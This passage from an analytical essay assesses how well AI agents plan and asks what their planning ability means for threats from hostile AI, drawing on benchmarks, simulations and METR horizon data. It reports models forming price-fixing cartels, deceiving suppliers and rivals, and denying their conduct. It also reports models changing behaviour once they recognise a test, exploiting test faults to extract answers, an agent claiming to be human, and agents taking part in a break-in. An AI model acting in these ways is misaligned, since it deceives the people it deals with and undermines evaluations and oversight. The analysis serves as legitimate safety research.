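| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than the ten best, so adding more opinions did not help.

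AI systems have also begun to win open forecasting competitions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one came first in the Metaculus Cup on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth. Shortly before, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company had warned in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

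Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters has only barely held so far, and AI closed the gap with those forecasters within about a year. An AI system also doesn't need to forecast better than people to have an advantage in planning, because it could make a rough forecast for each of a million plans, which no team of superforecasters has time to do.

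Most of the questions in these tests ask whether something will happen, but a planner needs to know what would happen if it acted in a certain way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a better test.

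Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Hikers who hire a guide might drown more often than those who don't, because people hire guides when the river is high. A forecaster who knew this could correctly predict more drownings among parties with guides, and a planner who relied on that forecast would decide not to hire one. The planner needs to know how a guide would change the risk for the same party on the same day.

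Nobody can observe both outcomes in real life, so it is hard to check a forecaster's answers to such questions. Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This might show how much less accurate AI systems are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones, though a real society is harder to predict than the game.

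Forecasters may also do worse when there are few past examples to learn from. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that the main advantage of AI systems is the ability to do an enormous amount of research and base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before. Astral Codex Ten notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, where the past has been a poor guide. A plan that nobody has imagined would have few precedents, so an AI system might be least able to judge the kind of plan that Diaz fears most.

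### Battle plans

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), that compared plans made by software with plans made by its own staff. The plans were "courses of action" for simulated combat. After the first trial, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense, officials said that AI tools had helped staff make decisions seven times faster and produce three times as many valid solutions.

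In the second trial, staff and AI tools each had to plan how to strike a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. But Major General Robert Claude said the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and the developers had only two weeks to build the tools.

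The U.S. Air Force's official account of that trial, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as the staff. This is compatible with General Claude's remarks if the staff's plans also had errors. The account also says that in one case 70% of the software's recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%.

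Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports for the Air Force that 97% of the best software's plans in the third trial were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. Henley does not give the number of plans or say who judged them, and compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The simulation also did not fully include weather, so operators had to announce effects such as airfield closures themselves. One lieutenant who took part described some of the AI plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point.

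Still, if these figures are roughly right, software can already produce certain kinds of military plan faster than trained staff and with fewer mistakes. This may be partly because much of what makes such a plan workable can be calculated. A program can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel, will arrive on time and has a possible route, much as Comparator can check the steps of a proof. A hostile AI system could probably check the practical parts of its own plans similarly, so people should not count on it to make elementary mistakes.

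But a plan can pass all these checks and still lose. If 48% of a set of plans are workable, discarding the rest roughly doubles the chance of picking a workable one, but the planner still has to decide which of those is best. Which plan is best depends on what the enemy does next, and the fuel calculation doesn't include that.

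## How AI agents plan in simulated businesses and unfamiliar games

A planner that cannot tell in advance which plan is best may still succeed by starting with a reasonable one and improving it as results come in. Researchers can study this safely by having an AI agent run a simulated company and measuring how much money it has at the end. The agent has no list of correct moves, and many of its decisions bring results only weeks later. Making money is a harmless goal, but it requires some of the same abilities a hostile planner would need, such as budgeting, judging whom to trust and recovering from mistakes.

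### A year with a vending machine

The best-known of these tests is *Vending-Bench 2*, made by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI agents. An agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with customers who demand refunds. Some suppliers cheat, deliveries come late, and a supplier the agent relies on can go out of business. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, so an agent has many chances to lose track of what it was doing. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

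Some models lose money because they trust suppliers too easily. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 paid one supplier before it had an order specification, and that the supplier turned out to have closed. GPT-5.1 also bought energy drinks for $6.

The table shows how the leading scores have risen. The first two figures come from *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, and the others from Andon Labs' leaderboard in September 2026.

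| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so the best balance nearly doubled in about seven months. But newer models do not always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls that model a step back in performance, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives Opus 5.5 an average of $9,235, less than Opus 5's. Small differences also mean little, because Andon Labs puts a margin of about $2,100 on Opus 5's average, far more than Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.7.

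Even $15,515 may be well short of what is possible. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year, or about $170 a day, whereas GPT-6 Astra made about $41 a day. Andon Labs calculated what a good strategy ought to earn in the simulator, and no person has played the year and made that much. A real player would probably waste some of the year finding out which suppliers were honest. Epoch AI therefore goes too far in concluding that the top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance.

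Another weakness of the test is that an agent may recognise it. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model knew it was being tested and remembered details from the paper describing the test. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. These suspicions were partly correct, since the published description of the test mentions both kinds of trouble. The model also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. If its suspicions made it cautious, the low score reflects how it treats tests more than how well it can plan.

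### Rivals at the same location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. Arena balances are not comparable with the balances above, because each agent's income depends on what its rivals do.

Some agents tried to eliminate competition. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, denied doing so several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

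In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in a simulated vending competition under human pseudonyms, which concealed which models they were but not that they were AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reports that it finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

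Proposing a minimum price and then undercutting it is a good strategy if the rivals keep to the agreement. It is less clear that GPT-5.6 Sol planned both steps from the start. It may have proposed the minimum intending to keep to it, then undercut it when a chance to sell more came up.

In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 wrote down a longer plan to make a competitor dependent on it for stock, so that it could control his supplies and dictate his prices. In other Andon Labs business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

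Three newer models did not collude when tested together in September, though all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it had not paid for. The table gives their average balances in the Arena and in the ordinary test, where each ran a machine alone.

| Model | Arena | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | $10,537 |

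All three made less money with rivals nearby, as expected. The Arena averages come from only four games, so the $164 gap between second and third place isn't meaningful.

The Arena agents not only produced ideas but also exploited a rival's shortage or trust, which is part of strategic planning. But price-fixing and lying to suppliers are well-known tactics. The Arena results therefore give some support to Karnofsky's worry about large numbers of competent agents, and very little to Diaz's worry about plans that nobody could imagine. The rivals were also language models, and nobody knows whether people would have been harder to fool.

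### Five hundred days as chief executive

A language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, which raises a similar doubt. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) object in *CEO-BENCH* that the model can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. For instance, an agent might get a discount by promising enormous future orders that no real supplier would believe. In CEO-Bench, fixed rules decide almost everything; for example, a simulated customer subscribes only if the product is good enough for the price.

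The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It can also search a database of sales, cancellations and complaints. The agent cannot see how satisfied the 26 groups of customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from the records. Spending on the product reduces cash immediately, but the benefit may take weeks. Meanwhile, customers' preferences change and competitors catch up. If the company runs out of cash, the simulation ends.

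Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, three times each. The table shows a selection.

| Player | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based program | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 |
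| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 |

In their best runs, only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 finished with more money than they started with. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point but never finished a run with more than about $33,000.

The program that beat all the agents is very simple. It charges fixed prices, spends a fixed amount each day on developing and advertising the product for one group of customers, and adjusts its computing capacity to recent use. Its success fits Barak and Edelman's suspicion that sophisticated strategy often does no better than a rule of thumb. But the comparison favoured the program. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it in the same simulated world and reported the best, whereas each model had three attempts. The program also used the simulator's table of which advertising channel works best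 for each group, information the agents had to discover for themselves. So the result shows that a simple and very profitable plan existed and that no agent did as well, but not that the agents planned worse than a simple program with the same information would have.

Strong runs differed from weak ones partly in how well the agents found out hidden facts. An agent that chose advertising channels at random would spend 20% of its advertising money on the best channel for each customer group. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did better, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also forecast their own cash four weeks ahead much more accurately. They put more of their development money into improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors were slower to match. The share was 88% for Fable 5, 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20.

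Chen and colleagues measured planning by counting how often the word "if" appeared in each agent's notes. The stronger models used it more. This measure is rather crude, because an agent can write "if" many times and never act on it. The programs the agents wrote are better evidence. On day 469, for example, Fable 5 estimated its cash over the remaining weeks for several rates of customer loss, including a bad case in which it would switch to a cheaper service and cut spending.

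The profitable models ran the company in different ways. Fable 5 kept some customers and kept revising its plan until near the end. Opus 4.8 experimented early, built up a cash reserve and then became passive, and it had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Because only the final cash counts, running the company down can be a sensible way to finish the simulation, although most shareholders would object to it in a real business.

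Two further experiments help to explain why the task is hard:

- Chen and colleagues removed the competitor from a version of the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the task became much easier. This was only one model, but it suggests that tests without any opposition may overstate how well an agent would plan against an opponent.
- They also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and none of the models they tried made a profit. They take this as a sign that agents are weak even at short-term goals. But 50 days may be too short for any investment to pay off, since Fable 5's best run over 500 days had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30.

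### Dishonest clients and foreign markets

Two other business simulations reached similar results in different ways. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 12 models a simulated start-up with $200,000 and a year to run it. The agent chooses contracts from a marketplace and assigns employees to them. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work grows until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. The pay looks good, so the agent can identify these clients only by noticing that their jobs keep failing.

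The agent needs to remember earlier events, but it can see only the last 20 turns of its history and whatever it has written in a notebook. Use of the notebook was the best predictor of success. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent wrote nothing about blacklisting dishonest clients, and half of the models accepted these clients' jobs more often than they would have by choosing at random. Failure to spot dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. Five of the 12 models made a profit, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of $1.27 million.

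These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But some people would set traps for an agent acting against them, and an agent that kept going back to a client who had already cheated it would be fairly easy to catch.

In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), agents run an export shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in several countries. The products and supplier prices come from real listings on Alibaba.com, and the agent must also handle tariffs, permits and customers' questions. Each of 15 models played ten times, starting with $80,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, averaging $188,488, but 51% of all runs lost money.

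Here too, a program following a strategy that people wrote in advance did much better than any model. The best such program made $436,195. Unlike the program in CEO-Bench, it used only information that the agents could also see, so one objection to the CEO-Bench result doesn't apply here. It was also much more elaborate, and kept revising its estimates of demand as sales came in. Its designers may still have had an advantage, because they had built the simulated market and knew what kinds of strategy were likely to work in it.

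Business Arena also shows that doing one part of the job well is not enough to run a business well. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84% of customers' inquiries into sales, the highest share of any model, but its business did poorly overall. MiniMax M2.5 worked out that delivery costs differed between countries, then charged the same price everywhere. In one run, it sold 98 of its 142 orders for less than they cost to supply.

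Other agents repaired their own mistakes, which is an important part of carrying out a plan. By day 19 of one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock, some of which was hardly selling. It stopped the program that had been running the shop, sold off the slow stock and wrote a new program that paused advertising and raised prices to a safe level, and the business survived. Defenders should not assume that an agent's plan will collapse after its first serious error.

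Models rank differently across the simulations. Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in YC-Bench, but Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in Business Arena. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in CEO-Bench, yet it averaged only about $5,700 on Vending-Bench 2. If planning were a single ability that all these tests measured well, their rankings should be more consistent. Perhaps each test mostly rewards a certain style of business, so it would be unwise to infer from one test how a model would plan in a different setting.

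### Games without instructions

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about running businesses, which helps them in these simulations but makes it harder to tell how well they would handle something new. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, places agents in games they have never played. The agents get no instructions, and their score depends on how efficiently they learn the rules. People can solve all of the games.

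When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that by July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, while the next-best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Testing each of these two models cost more than $20,000. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

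The adapter in that title greatly affected the score. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% came from a run with the foundation's standard harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it can do and what it keeps in memory. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing its memory.

The same model played in both cases, and the extra 37 points probably came largely from better use of what it had already learned. A player who forgets what a button does has to find out again, and loses points for efficiency. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score is a better guide to what somebody could achieve with this one. An agent can therefore become much more capable without anyone training a new model.

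In CEO-Bench, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with their developers' programming tools, Claude Code and Codex, than with a minimal harness. They took fewer actions per simulated day, possibly because those tools include instructions meant for software engineering. A low score may therefore mean only that the model was run with unsuitable software, and someone trying to build a dangerous agent could keep testing harnesses until one worked.

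### What the simulations leave out

In these simulated businesses, no time passes while the agent thinks. In CEO-Bench it can take as many actions as it likes before moving to the next week, and in YC-Bench it advances the clock itself. Real rivals would keep acting in the meantime, although an AI system's speed might partly make up for this.

These tests also leave little room for creativity. CEO-Bench represents the whole product as a single number for quality, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing it. An agent can find a better price, but it can't win by inventing a new kind of product. The tests therefore can't show whether a very inventive planner would have an advantage.

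The simulated businesses lack active resistance, which is their most important omission as tests of planning against people. Suppliers cheat the agent and competitors take its customers, but nobody tries to find out what it is planning, take away its tools or switch it off.

Real customers are also harder to win than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think of businesses and run them with real money. One of these businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

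Still, these results may soon be out of date. Chen, Pan and their colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, which scored eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3 and made about 60% more money on Vending-Bench 2. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run in CEO-Bench would have needed about 40% more cash to beat the simple program.

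## How AI agents handle long tasks and real surroundings

A plan that takes a month has more chances to go wrong than one that takes an afternoon. An agent running a simulated shop can usually make back some of the money it loses. But in many plans, a single mistake can undo all the earlier progress.

### Compounding error

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can handle. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

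The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to extend this measure to longer and shorter tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, however far it has got. (The minutes are again human working time.) If h is the agent's 50% time horizon and t is the length of the task, then:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

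An agent with a horizon of 16 hours would complete a 32-hour task a quarter of the time. A plan that would take a person 160 hours, or four working weeks, would succeed about 0.1% of the time. If the horizon doubled four times, to 256 hours, the same plan would succeed about 65% of the time. Recent estimates have the horizon doubling roughly every four months, so the success rate may not stay reassuringly low for long.

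By the same formula, an agent that has to succeed 99% of the time can only take on tasks about one-seventieth as long as its 50% horizon. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, that is about 14 minutes. This matters for any step a planner can attempt only once.

### Second attempts

The formula treats every failure as final. It fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve, and Ord took this as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to recover better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took around 12 hours, where the formula predicts 0.4%. (Ord's article gives the prediction as about 6%, which looks like a mistake.) Some of this difference may come from averaging over people of different ability, since the most able would account for most of the successes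 on long tasks.

Recovering from failures can greatly improve an agent's odds. Suppose the 160-hour plan has ten stages, each with a 50% chance of success. With one attempt at each stage, the plan succeeds 0.1% of the time, as before. With up to three attempts at each stage, it succeeds 26% of the time, and with up to five, 73%.

Retrying works only if the agent notices each failure and the failure does no lasting damage. Programming often meets both conditions, because a program that crashes gives an error message and can be run again. A plan against people often doesn't meet them, since a guard who turns down a bribe will probably tell somebody before the agent has made several more attempts.

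### Does an agent become safer as it goes on?

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant failure rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve. Hamilton (2026) had found the constant rate implausible, partly because a two-day task is likely to differ in kind from a two-hour one. The new curve adds a number k:

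chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is below 1, the failure rate seems to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies these estimates to the 160-hour plan.

| Value of k | Success with a 16-hour horizon | Success with a 256-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 0.1% | 65% |
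| 0.6 (AI agents) | 6% | 59% |
| 0.37 (people) | 20% | 56% |

If the agent's horizon is 16 hours and k is 0.6, the plan is about sixty times as likely to succeed as Ord first thought. Under the same curve, agents are less reliable on short tasks, and the 99% horizon falls from 14 minutes to less than one minute. Ord warns that such figures are deeply uncertain, because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

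The value of k also may not describe what happens during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that the curves compare different tasks, and nobody has observed the failure rate falling within a single task. If an agent had a constant failure rate on every task, with a half-life of 64 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and 4 hours on the rest, its average success rate would be about 45% at 16 hours and 9% at 160 hours. The failure rate would appear to fall, but only because nearly all the successes on long tasks would come from the tasks that suit the agent.

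Tasks do seem to differ a great deal in how reliably an agent completes them. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length and always failed on another third. So even where the overall success rate is 50%, retrying doesn't help with many tasks. Five attempts at a stage the agent cannot do are no better than one, so the 73% above is too optimistic. However, a planner that knew its own strengths could build its plan from stages it nearly always completes.

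Zhao uses repeated runs to investigate whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to complete a task twice in a row as to complete a task that is twice as long. If agents become more reliable as they go on, they should complete the longer task more often, because they are less likely to fail in its second half than after a fresh start. Zhao found no model that clearly became more reliable. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data sets, the evidence suggested that the failure rate rises during a task. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The analysis relies on assumptions that cannot be checked with these data, and longer tasks may simply get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

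### Carrying out somebody else's plan

An agent can fail because its plan was bad or because it made mistakes carrying out a good plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated these two causes by giving language models the plan. Each model received a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it received a word and had to look up the number and add it to a running total.

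Nearly all the models got the first sum right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete half the time is:

steps = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. This gain of less than one percentage point would barely show up in a test of short tasks, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Barak and Edelman point out that a small chance of a dead end ruins long tasks. By the same reasoning, slightly reducing that chance makes much longer tasks feasible.

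However, the models' accuracy fell as the turns went by, and Sinha and colleagues suspected that earlier mistakes were causing later ones. They tested this by editing the record of earlier turns that each model could see. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible.

Reasoning before answering removed this effect. It also helped with a harder version of the task, in which a model had to add up many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning, could not complete four steps, but its reasoning counterpart R1 completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

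All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and any agent with a programming tool could do the sums with a few lines of code. Still, the experiment supports the critics' view that knowing what to do is different from doing it reliably. It also suggests that poor execution is a weak safeguard, because one change in how models work removed much of the problem.

### How long the horizons are

When Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more. It warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The 80% horizon is always much shorter. It was about 15 minutes for the best model in 2025, and about four hours for Mythos Preview, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam. (Naam, in *The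 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the figure in order to criticise it.)

Cheating by models has made these measurements even harder. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

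| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting rule-breaking as failure makes sense when measuring whether a model can do the work as instructed. It is less clearly right for judging danger, since a hostile planner would have no reason to follow the rules.

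METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Ord's original formula would give the 160-hour plan a 6% chance of success, and Hamilton's curve would give it 20%.

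Estimates of the growth rate vary. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on its older set of tasks. The November figure is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. These estimates cover different periods and tasks, so they do not necessarily conflict, but a forecast for the 160-hour plan depends heavily on which one is used. Four doublings take 14 months at the fastest rate and more than two years at the slowest.

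Some doublings of the time horizon may also represent more progress than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that part of the earlier growth was easier than it looked. Nobody knows whether there are similar ranges among tasks that take weeks, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI.

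### Tasks that nobody designed as tests

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they come with clear instructions and a program can score the result. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for information. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when someone judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

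OpenAI has published figures for tasks its own researchers gave to agents. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run the models.

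Ord's formula converts these figures into rough horizons. If we take three hours and six hours as typical lengths, the 50% horizon rose from between 1.4 and 2 hours in March to between 2.7 and 4 hours in the autumn, which is still far short of a working week. The horizon doubled in about seven months, roughly half the speed of METR's latest trend.

Naam draws a similar conclusion from the same data and Google's published figures. After adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths projected from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

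Some of the gap comes from how each organisation measures length. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. That could explain most of the difference at 50% success, though not at 80%. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the agents have improved faster than the percentages show.

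These agents worked for people who wanted them to succeed, with computers and documentation that the company supplied. A hostile agent would lack much of that help, so its reliability would probably be closer to the figures for real work than to METR's, and perhaps worse than either.

### A shop in an office

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent run a real shop in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had a notes tool and web search, and talked to customers over the messaging service Slack, according to Willison's *Project Vend*. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

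The AI agent lost money. The Decoder reports that it sold goods below cost and gave discounts over about a month. Anthropic adds that mischievous employees talked it into selling products at a substantial loss, including cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model and gave the agent software to keep track of customers. They also put it under an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which was supposed to set goals and approve strategies. Direct discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though The Decoder describes the chief executive's results as mixed. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*.

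The improvement is real, but several things changed at once and Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up, so nobody can say how much of the profit came from a better model and how much from people noticing and fixing problems. Andon Labs also handled the logistics. An agent trying to harm people could not expect them to redesign its organisation after poor results, although a human accomplice might.

Project Vend is more informative than a simulation in one respect, because some of the customers were trying to fool the agent. They did it for fun, with no training and little at stake, and in the first phase they succeeded easily. Later versions were harder to exploit. Newer models would presumably be harder still to fool, but people defending themselves against an AI would also try harder than these customers did.

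### Research without a known answer

A planner facing a new situation has to work out which questions matter. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this using two AI papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not look up the answers. They gave agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

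The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had already chosen their own way of answering the question, which may have made them hard to please. Even so, the pattern matches a survey that accompanied the figures above, in which OpenAI's staff thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one doubted that this would last.

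Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results fit the earlier evidence about choosing among plans. Agents can do a lot of technical work once the aim is clear, but they are much weaker at deciding what is worth doing. This weakness offers some protection against an agent working alone, but less against a person who supplies the judgement and leaves the labour to agents, as many researchers already do.

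### Getting people to help

An AI system that had to work through people would first have to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament.

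The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised live for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems remained more persuasive after coaching that let the experts practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at important moments.

The advantage seems to have come mainly from speed and volume. When the researchers made the AI reply at human speed, with messages of human length, the coached experts did equally well. The AI systems could put many more facts into the same conversation, but they had apparently not found arguments that no human would think of. This further supports Karnofsky's version of the worry over Diaz's.

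The study makes it hard to argue that AI's gains in persuasion are small, but it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about people acting against their own interests. Someone who changes their mind about an issue after a good conversation has not been harmed. Persuading an engineer to disable a safety system would probably be much harder. It would also take longer, and the engineer could ask a colleague about it.

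### Harm without a harmful goal

According to METR's August 2026 investigation, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a coordinated break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a security test that July, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Agents can therefore already cause organised harm without having harm as their final goal.

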